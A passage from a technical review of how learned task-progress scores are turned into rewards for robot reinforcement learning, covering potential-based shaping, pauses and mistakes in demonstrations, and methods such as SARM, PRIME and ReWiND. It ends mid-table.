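The guarantee therefore doesn't hold when a progress score is the only reward. Either the rewards cancel completely, or they depend on the score in a way that the theorem doesn't cover. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) also distinguishes between adding a learned reward to the task reward and replacing the task reward with it. The theorem has a partial converse. Among bonuses that depend only on the current state, the action and the next state, no other form is safe in every environment.

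The score can change during training, as it does in methods that refine their model while the policy practises. Bahrpeyma describes how Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko extended the theorem to this case in 2012. In their version, the sum still telescopes if the score added on entering a state is the same one subtracted on leaving it. Many algorithms store past steps and learn from them again later, and updating only one of the two scores in a stored step breaks the cancellation.

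### The score at the end of an episode

The original theorem didn't specify what score a goal state should have. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows that this score can change which final state the agent prefers. In his example, an agent can end the episode in either of two states. The first has a task reward of 100 and a score of 10, and the second has a task reward of 0 and a score of 1,000. With shaping, entering the first gives a reward of 100 + 10γ and entering the second gives 1,000γ, so the agent prefers the second whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

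His remedy is to set the score to zero wherever an episode stops, including at a time limit. If the score were set to zero only at the goal, the robot in the lamp example would still earn 0.8 for finishing, but it would keep its 0.7 for waiting. With a success reward of 0.5, it would earn only 0.3 for finishing, which is less than it would earn for waiting.

*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out that if final scores are set to zero and the task reward is zero except at the goal, all failed attempts again get the same total. A robot that waits at a score of 0.9 gets −0.2, and so does one that never moves. The paper therefore keeps non-zero final scores, even though they may change the best policy.

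The individual steps still carry information, since the robot gets a reward as soon as it approaches the socket and the offsetting penalty comes later. An algorithm that updates its value estimates one step at a time can use this information, but one that judges an action by adding up all the rewards that follow gets much less from it. The shaping rewards from state s onward add up to −Φ(s) whichever action the robot takes there, so they can reduce noise when the algorithm compares actions but don't favour any of them.

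### How a score can slow learning

Shaping is equivalent to giving the agent an initial guess about value. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proves this for Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimates of Q(s, a). An agent that receives shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that doesn't but starts with each estimate higher by Φ(s). The two agents also behave identically if they choose actions by comparing estimates within a state, as most agents do.

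A bad guess can slow learning. Wiewiora cites earlier results showing that, in tasks with a goal, the time needed to find the goal at all can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions if the initial estimates are too low. The theorem guarantees the best policy, which may be very different from the policy a robot has learned after two hours of practice.

Even a perfect progress score can fail to help an agent learn. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* describes an agent crossing a 25-by-25 grid with the true optimal value function as Φ. The agent learned quickly when all the estimates in its table started at 0, but it hadn't settled on a good route after 100,000 steps when they started at 1 or −1. The paper also identifies two ways the size of the score matters.

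One comes from discounting. A step that raises the score by δ earns a negative shaping reward if

δ < Φ(s)(1 − γ)/γ

The threshold rises with the score, so the problem is worst near the goal. (One sentence in the paper says it is worst at low scores, which contradicts this inequality.) With γ = 0.99 and a score of 0.9, the threshold is about 0.009. A robot working at the pace of a 100-frame demonstration gains 0.01 per step, for a reward of only 0.0009. At half that pace, its reward is −0.004 per step, even though it is making real progress. Standing still gives −0.009, so slow progress is still the better action, but a learner may take some time to discover that.

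The progress scores should be scaled to suit the success reward. The step into the goal earns the success reward minus the score of the state before it. If a designer multiplies the lamp scores by 10 to make the guidance stronger, a score of 0.9 becomes 9, and that step gives a reward of 1 − 9 = −8. The robot's first success then looks like a very bad outcome. For a success reward of 1 and initial estimates of 0, the scores before the goal should lie between 0 and 1, as normalized progress scores already do.

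Subtracting a constant from the scores can stop small advances from earning negative rewards. But if the scores run from −1 to 0, ending the episode at −0.8 earns a reward of 0.8, even if the robot has failed. The best policy is the same, but an inexperienced robot may spend a lot of its practice ending episodes early.

### Robo-Dopamine's case against paying the change

Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Robo-Dopamine*, argue that many robot systems use progress scores in a form that rewards stagnation. Their own score comes from a vision-language model that estimates progress from several cameras. Suppose each step pays the plain change, but the agent discounts later rewards. The total over n steps is then

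−Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ)[Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + … + γⁿ⁻²Φ(sₙ₋₁)] + γⁿ⁻¹Φ(sₙ)

As n grows, the last term vanishes. The rest, apart from the constant −Φ(s₀), is proportional to the discounted sum of all the scores. Rewarding the change in score therefore amounts to rewarding the score itself, and Tan and colleagues conclude that the robot will reach a high score and stay there. They call this the "semantic trap".

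The algebra is right, but the conclusion doesn't follow if success ends the episode, because n is then finite and the last term remains. That term is worth exactly as much as holding the final score forever, so finishing at 1.0 still beats waiting at 0.9. With γ = 0.9, the lamp robot earns 0.741 for finishing and 0.66 for waiting. The main weakness is this small lead, which a modest error in the score or a risky last step can reverse.

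Tan and colleagues' experiments fit this weaker version of the argument. On three real-world tasks, their full method succeeded 85.0% of the time. Without potential-based shaping, success fell to 41.3%, and they report that the robot settled in "good-enough" states. But they compare against only one alternative reward, so the result can't separate the effect of the discounted score from that of the success reward.

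The simulated results look closer to what the theorem predicts. Across ten tasks, policies reached 81.0% success with shaping and 79.9% with the success reward alone, but the shaped policies needed only 395 rollouts to reach 80% of their final success rate, compared with 560 for the unshaped ones. On eight real-world tasks the gap in success was much larger, 95.2% against 68.0%. The baseline there was a separately published method, so the reward may not be the only difference.

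Tan and colleagues' success reward is also less independent of the progress score than the theorem requires. To avoid having a person watch the robot, they declare success when the score reaches 0.95. Shaping then preserves the best policy for that automatic signal, so if the model gives 0.96 to a plug that is almost in, the best policy is to leave it there.

### What current systems pay

How to turn a progress score into a reward depends largely on whether the robot has a success signal that its designers trust. Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) have no such signal in *SOLE-R1*, and use a model's score at every step as the only reward. They tested potential-based shaping and found the plain score sufficient. Rank2Reward and Video-Language Critic also reward the level of the score, but Video-Language Critic adds a large success bonus, which gives the robot less incentive to delay finishing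 the task.

VIP, LIV and the steps-to-go model of Ghasemipour and colleagues use the change in score as the reward without multiplying the next score by γ, so the theorem doesn't cover them when the agent discounts future rewards. TimeRewarder's reward is a predicted change in progress plus a success bonus. *Not All Actions Contribute Equally* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduces PRIME, whose reward is the decrease in the estimated distance to completion plus a bonus to encourage the robot to finish.

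*Event2Reward* (Nie, Fan and colleagues, 2026) follows the theorem most closely. It adds potential-based shaping to the environment's own reward and sets the score to zero in terminal states, so the score guides the robot before completion and the environment determines what counts as completion. It multiplies the shaping term by 1, so the strength of the guidance depends on the scale of the model's predictions. π∗0.6 avoids converting a score into a reward, because its value model only labels recorded actions.

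## When later is not better: pauses, mistakes, repeats and detours

A progress score can be wrong before anyone uses it as a reward. Labels based on frame order keep rising even when demonstrators hesitate, or drop things and pick them up again. For each case, the table shows what happens to true progress, to these labels, and to a score based on closeness to a picture of the finished task.

| Case | True progress | Time-based label | Closeness to a goal image |
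|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Stays level | Rises | Stays level |
| Mistake and recovery | Falls, then rises | Rises | Usually falls, then rises |
| Search | Stays level until the search succeeds | Rises | Wanders |
| Repeated steps that look alike | Rises | Rises, so one image has several labels | Rises and falls with each repeat |
| Task with no end point | Undefined | Rises | No goal image exists |
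| Necessary detour | Rises | Rises | Falls, then rises |

Only mistakes break the monotonicity assumption, because they make true progress fall. Pauses and searches break the stronger assumption behind the labels, that progress always rises. When steps repeat, progress still rises, but the same image can appear at several levels of progress. Detours are a problem for rewards based on goal images, but not for rewards based on time order.

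Under normalized time, a pause also distorts the labels of the frames around it. Suppose a demonstrator works for 10 frames, stops for 50 and works for another 90. The work stays 10% complete throughout the pause, but the labels rise from 0.07 to 0.40 while the scene doesn't change. The other 90% of the work is squeezed into the remaining 60% of the scale. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues list waiting, searching and careful alignment as causes of such plateaus, and point out that a model also has to distinguish slow but useful work from no work at all. Searching is hard to label because the demonstrator learns where the object isn't, which the current frame doesn't show. Probabilistic temporal ranking handles such cases by making similar images share a reward.

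How often mistakes occur depends on who controls the robot. In *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) marked the errors in 3,156 robot recordings, all of which ended in success. People operating the robot made mistakes in 18 of 1,953 recordings of parcel handling and 66 of 959 recordings of scanning medicine bottles. When a learned policy handled the bottles and a person stepped in to correct it, 179 of 244 recordings contained a mistake. If a reward model is trained on clean demonstrations, setbacks may therefore be rare in its training data but occur in most of the attempts it has to score.

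### Wiping a table

Suppose a robot wipes a table with back-and-forth strokes. A six-frame demonstration shows the cloth alternating between the left edge (A) and the right edge (B): A, B, A, B, A, B. The camera can't see the dirt, so all the A frames look the same, and so do all the B frames.

There are nine pairs of one A and one B. B is later in six of them, because three B frames follow the first A, two follow the second and one follows the third. A is later in the other three. The Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when the model gives B a probability of 6/9 of ranking higher, which means a score gap of

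log(6/3) = ln 2 ≈ 0.69

Pairs of identical images have no effect, since their scores are always equal. If A has a score of 0, the score over the six frames is 0, 0.69, 0, 0.69, 0, 0.69. It rises and falls with the strokes, so it is no higher after five strokes than after one.

Even the gap of 0.69 only reflects where the recording happens to stop. With one more A frame at the end, A and B would each come later in six of the twelve pairs, and the gap would be zero. With ten frames of each kind, ending on B, the gap would be log(11/9), or about 0.20. Normalized time has the same problem, because in the original recording its labels average 0.50 for A frames and 0.67 for B frames.

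A robot rewarded with the score at each step will probably hold the cloth still at the right edge. If the reward is the change in score, every return stroke cancels the gain from the stroke before. If only increases are rewarded, the robot will wipe, but nothing in the reward will make it stop when the table is clean. Camera images that showed the dirt disappearing would solve the problem, since the frames would then differ.

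### Real tests with scenes that recur

Ye, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethink Before You Execute*, created this conflict on purpose. Their model estimates progress to determine when a robot should replan, and it trained normally on recordings of a robot fetching drinks. They then added a reversed copy to the end of each recording, so that every scene appeared twice, with two labels that sum to 1. The best estimate from the image alone is therefore always 0.5. After training on these recordings, the model's predictions showed no correlation with the labels.

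The model also received the step number and its own previous estimate, so it had enough information to fit the labels by counting. Ye and colleagues take its failure to do so as a sign that it relies on the scene, unlike most of the networks that de Boer and colleagues tested. But this result comes from one task with an artificial ending, and another network might have learned to count.

Real tasks with recurring scenes cause large errors too. For *ProgressCompass*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 120 recordings of 24 tasks in which the current frame doesn't determine progress. In one task, a robot presses the same button eight times. The scene looks the same just before each press, while true progress is 0, 12.5, 25 and so on up to 87.5 out of 100. The best single estimate, anywhere from 37.5 to 50, is off by 25 points on average. *ProgressCompass* proves more generally that, for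 two identical frames, any estimate from the current frame alone has an average error of at least half the difference in their progress.

Models that also receive earlier frames could do better, but the ones in this study mostly didn't. One model gave all eight presses nearly the same value. Across the whole collection, five progress models had average errors of 15.6 to 31.0 points. When the researchers gave the models the current step and its starting point on the progress scale, the errors fell by 77% to 82%, to between 3.4 and 6.7 points.

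Most of that improvement comes from the hint itself. The recordings have 4.6 steps on average, so a model that always guessed the midpoint of the correct step would be off by only about 5 points. When each step started from the model's own estimate for the end of the previous one, the errors fell by 7% to 70%, depending on the model. The researchers also had general-purpose vision-language models identify the current step and check when it was finished. This cut one progress model's error from 25.4 to 9.3 points, but it required running several models for every recording.

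### Detours and goal images

Some tasks require a step that makes the scene look less finished. *Universal Visual Decomposer* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a video in which someone opens a drawer, takes out a charger, plugs it in, switches on the power strip and partly closes the drawer. Frame order works well here because the drawer opens before it closes in every demonstration, but distance to the last frame works poorly. In embeddings such as VIP's, that distance falls steadily during a short video of one action but levels off or rises over several actions.

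The researchers use those breaks to divide the task. They go backwards from the last frame until they find a frame that is closer to the goal than the frame after it. That frame becomes a subgoal, and they continue backwards from there. A robot can then earn reward for approaching the current subgoal and switch to the next one when it gets close.

Subgoals helped most with new combinations of tasks. In a simulated kitchen, the researchers trained policies to imitate sequences of four chores and tested them on sequences that weren't in the training data. With VIP's embedding, the policies finished the whole sequence in 18.8% of attempts with subgoals and 3.5% without. On the training sequences, the rates were almost the same, at 73.7% and 73.6%.

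The method requires no labels, but it can't distinguish a detour from a mistake. If the demonstrator drops the charger, the distance to the goal grows until the charger lands and shrinks as the demonstrator retrieves it. The method would then treat the charger on the floor as a subgoal.

### Labelling the stages

The conflict between the quick and the hesitant demonstrator in the spoon example also arises in real recordings. *SARM* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of folding a T-shirt. Flattening the shirt may take a few movements or many, so the same flat shirt can have a normalized time from 0.2 to 0.8.

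Their remedy is to have people mark where each stage of the task starts and ends. Write aₖ for the average share of a demonstration that stage k takes up, Pₖ₋₁ for the total share of all earlier stages, and τ for the fraction of the current stage that has passed. The label is

y = Pₖ₋₁ + aₖτ

In the researchers' larger set of recordings, grabbing the shirt takes 5% of the time on average, moving it to the centre 5%, flattening it 25%, folding it 55% and putting it in the corner 10%. A shirt that has just been flattened is therefore labelled 0.35 in every demonstration. In the spoon example, the same method would label the open drawer 0.45 for both demonstrators and give every later frame a higher label.

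Within a stage, the label rises with elapsed time, so a pause halfway through folding counts as progress. The labels never fall, because the researchers discarded recordings with missing stages or serious mistakes. SARM learns about falling progress only from clips with some frames in reverse order.

SARM has one network that identifies the current stage and another that estimates how much of that stage is complete. Both receive the first frame of the attempt, eight frames from roughly the last eight seconds, and the robot's joint positions. Chen and colleagues tested SARM by using it to sort 36 folding attempts by a robot into successes, partial successes and failures. It got 35 right, compared with 27 for ReWiND, an earlier reward model that learns normalized time. The gap was smaller on a dish-unloading task, where SARM got 30 right and ReWiND got 28.

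They then used the scores to choose which actions a robot should imitate. They weighted each recorded action based on how much the score changed over the next 25 actions, which take less than a second. Gains above 0.01 received full weight, smaller gains received partial weight, and losses received none. The table shows how many of 12 folding attempts succeeded.

| Training data | Starting from a flat shirt | Starting from a crumpled shirt |
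|---|---|---|
| All 200 hours, equal weights | 1 | 0 |
| Only recordings under two minutes (20 hours) | 7 | 0 |
| All 200 hours, weighted by ReWiND | 6 | 3 |
| All 200 hours, weighted by SARM | 10 | 8 |

SARM's weights raised success from 8% to 83% with a flat shirt and from 0% to 67% with a crumpled one. Removing the slow recordings, without any reward model, achieved much of the gain with the flat shirt but didn't help at all with the crumpled one, so the crumpled shirt is stronger evidence for SARM. There, SARM succeeded in eight of 12 attempts and ReWiND in three, which is promising but not conclusive with so few attempts.

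The comparison also leaves out predicting the time remaining, a fix that needs no stage labels and isn't affected by delays before the shirt is flat. *Progress Predicts Policy* (2026) takes this approach for a robot that straightens a doll. Demonstrations lasted about 17 seconds when the robot only had to push the doll and about 28 seconds when it had to flip the doll first.

### Shortest paths through many demonstrations

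A stage label can't show that a demonstrator moved a peg two centimetres the wrong way. Wang, Tang and colleagues argue that in precise work, even good demonstrations contain drifting, overshooting and idling. When they removed low-quality recordings of a peg insertion, the success rate of plain imitation rose from 50% to 66.7%. Choosing individual moments with their method, PRIME, raised it to 100%.

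PRIME combines all the demonstrations into one graph, a network of points joined by links:

1. Each time step of each demonstration becomes a point, which stores the camera images and the 3D positions of the gripper and its two fingertips.
2. Links join consecutive steps of the same demonstration. They also join steps from different demonstrations if the robot is in nearly the same position and the images look similar from every camera.
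3. Each link has a length, ‖pᵢ − pⱼ‖ + α‖gᵢ − gⱼ‖, where p is the position of the gripper, g is the position of the fingertips and α is 0.1.
4. Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths, calculates the distance d(s) from each point to the nearest successful ending.

Links between demonstrations expose mistakes. Suppose a gripper is 10 cm from a socket, drifts 2 cm sideways, comes back and moves straight in. In that recording alone, the distance left to travel is 14 cm at the start, 12 cm after the drift and 10 cm after the return, so drifting counts as progress. Now suppose another demonstrator passed through the same starting point and went straight in. A path can switch to that recording, which reduces the starting distance to about 10 cm. The distances are now 10, 12 and 10 cm, so the drift counts as a loss of 2 cm. A pause leaves the distance unchanged because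 the gripper doesn't move.

A link would do harm if the robot couldn't get from one state to the other. To check for such links, the researchers added 20 new recordings, which each created more than 200 links on average, and had the robot attempt the moves. It could make over 99.4% of them. A network then learns to predict the distance d(s) from the images, the robot's position and the instruction, so that it can score new attempts. The reward for a group of 50 actions is how much they reduce this distance.

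In the real-arm experiments, the researchers again used progress to choose what to imitate, training the policy more often on stretches with a high reward. The "noisy" data include recordings with several failed insertions, and the "expert" data are good recordings with occasional slips. Each figure in the table is a success rate over 30 trials.

| Task and data | Plain imitation | Linear time | RECAP | SARM | PRIME |
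|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, noisy | 86.7% | 80.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 96.7% |
| Drawer, expert | 100.0% | 90.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Peg, noisy | 33.3% | 16.7% | 40.0% | 53.3% | 73.3% |
| Peg, expert | 86.7% | 76.7% | 93.3% | 73.3% | 100.0% |
| Harder peg, noisy | 20.0% | 10.0% | 30.0% | 23.3% | 70.0% |
| Harder peg, expert | 66.7% | 33.3% | 56.7% | 46.7% | 100.0% |
| Charger, noisy | 10.0% | 0.0% | 30.0% | 26.7% | 50.0% |
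| Charger, expert | 46.7% | 26.7% | 36.7% | 23.3% | 66.7% |

Linear time did worse than plain imitation in all eight rows, by 7 to 33 percentage points. One likely reason is that linear labels give every 50-step stretch of a recording the same gain. The model's predicted gains, which determine what the policy trains on, then differ only because the model averages across recordings and makes errors.

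RECAP is the training method of π∗0.6, but this comparison tests only its estimate of the time remaining, because every progress model was used with the same imitation procedure. It beat plain imitation in five rows, tied in one and lost in two. So a time-based target doesn't always do harm, and the choice between normalized time and time remaining seems to matter a lot. Both of RECAP's losses came with expert data, as did all three of SARM's. When the demonstrations are already good, using a mediocre progress score may hurt more than it helps.

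PRIME was best or tied for best in every row, including against four additional methods. Its lead was largest on noisy recordings of the harder peg task, where the next-best method reached 43.3%.

The researchers also tried the straight-line distance to the goal, without a graph. Set beside linear time on the noisy recordings, it shows the difference between mistakes and detours:

| Progress measure | Drawer | Harder peg |
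|---|---|---|
| Linear time | 80.0% | 10.0% |
| Straight-line distance to the goal | 33.3% | 56.7% |
| Shortest path (PRIME) | 96.7% | 70.0% |

In the drawer task, the robot must open a drawer before placing an object, so it has to go somewhere else before it can approach the goal. Straight-line distance fails there, and time order does fairly well. In the peg task, the route is simple but the demonstrators fumble, so time order fails and straight-line distance does fairly well. The shortest path does well on both tasks because it follows routes the demonstrators took but leaves out their unnecessary movements.

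A test on the harder peg task compared the methods' scores directly on pairs of frames. An experienced operator picked 120 pairs from clearly different stages and 120 pairs that differed only in small but important ways, such as a peg just above the hole and one that had drifted sideways. PRIME ordered 100% of the stage pairs and 92.5% of the fine pairs correctly. RECAP ordered 98.3% of the stage pairs correctly but only 68.3% of the fine pairs. Linear time was the best of the other methods on the fine pairs, with 70.0%, and guessing would give 50%. The fine pairs suit PRIME because its labels are built from gripper positions.

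In simulation, the robot practised by reinforcement learning, with a bonus for success. The researchers disturbed the demonstrations to imitate human error. In familiar settings, the success rate was 54.0% with the success bonus alone, 60.8% with linear time added and 67.4% with PRIME. In unfamiliar settings, the rates were 27.1%, 31.1% and 35.3%. Linear time helped in simulation even though it had hurt on the real arm, perhaps because the success bonus corrected some of its errors. Each figure is an average of three training runs, and the spread of about six points in familiar settings makes PRIME's lead over linear time there uncertain.

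### Labelled mistakes and a memory of the attempt

Wang, Niu and colleagues keep the mistakes in the training data and give them labels that decrease in value. Their dataset, ReSTEP, contains about 15.7 hours of recordings from one type of robot, with stages and errors marked. The parcel task has 18 marked errors and the bottle task has 400, including empty grasps and dropped objects.

Outside the errors, the labels work much like SARM's. During an error, the label falls by

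β = min(α, v/L)

per frame, where α is the rate at which it was rising before, v is its value when the error begins and L is the length of the error in frames. The v/L limit stops it from falling below zero. Afterwards, it rises just fast enough to reach the normal value at the end of the stage. Suppose the label has reached 0.40 at a rate of 0.002 per frame when the robot makes a 50-frame mistake. The label falls to 0.30. If the stage ends 100 frames later at 0.60, the label then rises by 0.003 per frame.

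This correctly lowers the measured progress during a mistake, but the size of the drop depends on how long the mistake lasted, not on how much work it undid. Measured progress falls less when a bottle rolls away in half a second than during a slow, harmless fumble.

The accompanying model, REMORA, predicts a distribution over 201 levels of progress. One of its two additions is a memory for each camera, with eight slots that the model updates at every frame. A learned gate sets how much of the old content to keep. The memory lets the model use events from long before the current frame.

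The other is a way of choosing a single value when the distribution has several peaks. REMORA picks the peak closest to its previous estimate:

ŷₜ = the peak z that minimizes |z − ŷₜ₋₁|

When the distribution for an open drawer has peaks at 0.30 and 0.60, REMORA chooses 0.30 if its last estimate was 0.28. The score can still fall if the distribution develops a peak at a lower value. However, after a wrong choice, the model may stay on the wrong peak for as long as that peak remains.

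Wang, Niu and colleagues trained SARM on the same labels, errors included, and compared the two models on held-out recordings. They measured how well the predictions matched the order of the labels rather than the order of the frames, because the usual measure, Value-Order Correlation (VOC), penalizes a correct drop in progress. In the table, roughness is the error in how the score's slope changes from one frame to the next, in thousandths, so lower is better.

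| Task | Model | Average error, in points out of 100 | Rank correlation with labels | Roughness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parcels | REMORA | 1.10 | 0.999 | 4.2 |
| Parcels | REMORA, median instead of peak | 1.09 | 0.999 | 3.9 |
| Parcels | SARM | 1.77 | 0.988 | 12.9 |
| Bottles | REMORA | 3.31 | 0.959 | 5.7 |
| Bottles | REMORA, median instead of peak | 6.04 | 0.870 | 7.0 |
| Bottles | SARM | 3.47 | 0.978 | 16.6 |

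The bottle task is the main test of setbacks, because 25 of its 120 recordings contain a mistake, compared with only one of the 196 parcel recordings in the test. On the bottle task, REMORA's average error is about 5% lower than SARM's, but SARM orders the frames better. REMORA's clear advantage is its smoother score, which matters when the reward is the change in score, because every jitter then becomes a small reward or penalty. The researchers didn't train a policy with either model, so it is unknown whether the smoother score leads to better behaviour.

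Choosing a peak made little difference on parcels but nearly halved the error on bottles, which fits its purpose of keeping track through confusing moments. The benefit of the memory is less clear. On parcels, the error was 1.10 with the memory and 1.14 with a version using four frames spread over the last three seconds. The researchers didn't run this comparison on bottles.

### The cost in labels and assumptions

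Several other groups have looked for labels that take less work than stage boundaries or describe setbacks more exactly. In *ARM* (2026), people compare two moments from a recording and mark the change as progress, regress or no real change, so they don't have to put a number on progress. A model trained on these answers then labels further recordings. *SARM2* (2026) replaces task-specific stages with 22 categories of movement that many tasks share.

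Nie and colleagues label the kind of event, when it happened and only the direction in which it changed progress. If a cup slips from the gripper, progress has clearly fallen, but nobody can say exactly by how much. *Predictive Long-Horizon Progress Modeling with Action-Aware Quantification* (Xu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) does assign amounts. Each type of action earns a fixed credit based on how long it usually takes, and a later action can cancel that credit, for example by knocking over a block that the robot has already placed.

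| Repair | Labels | Main assumptions and requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Time remaining | None | The rest of the task takes about as long in every demonstration |
| Subgoals from a goal image | None | Every move away from the goal is a necessary step |
| SARM | Start and end of each stage | A fixed order of stages, and steady progress within each |
| PRIME | Success or failure of each recording | Known gripper positions; distance moved measures the work left |
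| REMORA | Stages and the start and end of each error | Enough recorded mistakes; longer errors undo more work |
| ARM | Direction of change between two moments | The model's own labels are reliable enough to train on |
| Event labels | Type and time of each event | People can see when progress is lost and recovered |
| Action credits | Actions, their effects and their timing | Usual duration measures an action's contribution |

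Of the methods here that can detect a real setback, PRIME's labels take the least work to get, but it can't learn from ordinary video of people, which doesn't include gripper positions. It also depends on well-chosen thresholds for linking demonstrations. On the harder peg task, success rates ranged from 30% to 70% depending on the thresholds, compared with 20% for plain imitation. PRIME also doesn't solve the wiping problem, because all the A frames look the same and have the same gripper position. The graph would link the first stroke to the last, and the table would count as almost clean from the start.

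Researchers disagree about how much work labelling takes. *ARM* presents its three-way labels as a light alternative to numerical scores, while Wang, Tang and colleagues say that such labels take substantial time and labour. Xu and colleagues have a vision-language model propose the labels, then have people check all 300 recordings in the test set but only a sample of the 253,276 in the training set. Nie and colleagues had people label every recording they kept, without showing them a language model's labels. On 8,146 of these recordings, the people and the model agreed about the main type of event 88% of the time.

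The labels can also differ for the same event. When a gripper closes on nothing, Xu and colleagues give the attempt half credit and then take it back. Nie and colleagues record no loss of progress, since the robot never had the object. In ReSTEP, an empty grasp is an error, so progress falls. If the reward is the change in score, a missed grasp would be rewarded at first under the first scheme, receive nothing under the second and be penalized under the third.

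## Training on setbacks and failures, made and recorded

Labels that fall during a setback help only if the training data contain setbacks. Most robot datasets contain few, because people record demonstrations for robots to imitate and usually discard the failed ones. If a model trains only on successes, with normalized time as the label, the labels never fall. The model can fit the data by tracking how long the attempt has lasted, and its output may then keep rising whatever the robot does.

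Nie and colleagues measured the problem on 46 failed attempts in which a robot lost progress and never regained it. They took a model trained only on time labels and compared its score before each loss with its scores for 16 later frames. The model gave the later frame a lower score in just 42% of comparisons. Liu, Du and colleagues show a similar error in a value model whose output rises while a video of the task plays backwards.

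### Playing videos backwards

The cheapest remedy makes setbacks out of successes. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *ReWiND*, play part of a demonstration in reverse and lower the labels to match. From a demonstration of T frames, they pick a random frame i and a random number k. The training clip runs forwards to frame i and then back by k frames:

o₁, o₂, …, oᵢ, oᵢ₋₁, …, oᵢ₋ₖ

In a video of T frames, frame t has the label t/T while the clip plays forwards. If the clip reverses at frame i, the label after j steps back is (i − j)/T. Suppose a robot lifts a cup at frame 60 of a 100-frame video. Playing the video backwards for 20 frames from there makes the robot appear to put the cup down again, so the labels rise to 0.60 and then fall to 0.40. The model also trains on videos paired with the wrong instruction, in which every frame has the label 0.

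The model receives all the frames so far, so without rewinding it could learn to predict the label by counting them. Rewinding breaks the link between the number of frames and the label, because each rewound frame keeps the label it had in the forward sequence. A model that scored each image separately would learn nothing new from the rewound frames.

To make counting harder still, Zhang, Luo and colleagues mark the position of only the first frame in the model's input. When they marked every frame, the scores followed time more closely in successful videos of new tasks, with a rank correlation of 0.85 instead of 0.79. But the model became worse at ranking failed, nearly successful and successful attempts, with the correlation falling from 0.82 to 0.71. The researchers suggest that it had learned to predict rising rewards regardless of the input. Removing the rewound clips lowered the ranking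 correlation more, to 0.56. These figures come from 17 simulated tasks with six attempts each.

For the policy tests in simulation, they trained the reward model on five demonstrations each of 20 Meta-World tasks and about 356,000 recordings from Open X-Embodiment, a public collection of robot demonstrations. Policies then practised eight new tasks for 100,000 steps, with the progress score as the reward and a bonus for success. The policies reached a success rate of 79%, averaged over the middle half of the results, compared with about 40% with Video-Language Critic. On a real two-armed robot, an hour of practice raised average success on five tasks from 12% to 68%. With Video-Language Critic, it rose from 8% to 10%.

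These gains are large, but they come from the whole method. The researchers tested how rewinding affected the scores but didn't train a policy without rewinding. A person also had to report each success on the real robot.

### What reversed video leaves out

Some reversed clips show physically impossible motion. In a reversed video of pouring, beads leap out of the bowl and back into the jug. Zhang, Luo and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that it does no harm, because the robot will never produce such a sequence, so the model will never have to score one.

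That is a fair answer about impossible sequences, but reversed clips, like TimeRewarder's backward pairs, leave out any failure that doesn't look like a success played backwards. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) argue in *Position* that altered successes can't represent the failures of a robot acting on its own, whose small errors lead it into new situations. In one of their examples, ReWiND's score keeps rising while a robot pouring nuts from a cup spills some outside the plate.

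They also compared three reward models, including ReWiND, with human judgments of real attempts. The models agreed with people about which of two attempts was better 72% to 77% of the time for picking up and placing objects, but only 52% to 62% of the time for using tools. Guessing would give 50%. The researchers ranked attempts by the sum of their frame scores, which can favour longer attempts, so some of the disagreement may come from length.

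A simulator can produce failures that no demonstration contains. For SOLE-R1, Schroeder and colleagues add random deviations to a demonstrator's actions at any point in a task. Some attempts then end in failure, such as dropping an object after a good grasp, while others return to a later point in the demonstration. The researchers get progress labels from the simulator's record of object positions. Real videos have no such record, so for those they reverse the frames, as in ReWiND.

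### Judging whole attempts

Real failures are harder to label frame by frame, but a person can easily judge how an attempt turned out. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, train a vision-language model to give each attempt one score from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means that the final state shows no change towards the goal, and 5 means that it meets every requirement. Their low scores come from three sources:

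- **New instructions for old videos.** A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot is a success for that instruction. It is a partial success for putting the pepper on a shelf and a failure for cleaning the pot. Language models propose the new instructions, and a vision-language model rejects those whose scores don't fit the video.
- **Clipped successes.** The researchers cut successful videos off early, in the middle or late, and keep the original instruction.
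- **Real attempts.** RoboArena, a project in which people test robot policies in many settings, supplies successes and failures with human scores from 0 to 100, which the researchers convert to the five-point scale.

They trained a smaller version of the model on different mixtures of the sources to see which ones mattered. The table gives the average error in points on the five-point scale.

| Training data | Whole benchmark | RoboArena attempts only |
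|---|---|---|
| All sources | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| No clipped videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| No clipped or relabelled videos | 1.450 | 0.797 |

Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues conclude that RoboArena's failures alone are too narrow, because they all come from one type of robot. But much of the benchmark consists of videos clipped and relabelled in the same way as the training examples, which gives a model trained on those examples an advantage. Training on made failures had almost no effect on results for the RoboArena attempts. The results therefore don't show that made failures help a model recognize real ones.

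The larger version did work as a reward on a real arm, although the policy received it only at the end of each attempt. Practice with this reward raised success from 5% to 50% at moving a toy monkey and from 10% to 80% at opening a drawer, over 20 trials each. When a person judged success instead, the rates were 75% and 90%.

*Robometer* combines time labels with judgments of whole attempts. Each frame of a successful demonstration has its normalized time as a progress label. Most failures have no progress labels, and are used only in comparisons where the correct choice is a successful attempt at the same task. Other comparisons pair a forward clip with a rewound one, or a video that fits the instruction with one that doesn't. The model always receives eight frames of each video, so it can't use length as a clue. The training data contains over a million recordings from 21 types of robot.

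The researchers trained versions of the model with and without the comparisons and the failures, then tested them on recordings from laboratories that hadn't contributed to the training data. Agreement with time measures how closely the score follows elapsed time in successful videos. Ranking measures whether the model puts failed, partly successful and successful attempts in the right order. A perfect score on either measure is 1.

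| Training | Agreement with time | Ranking of attempts | Average gap between success and failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
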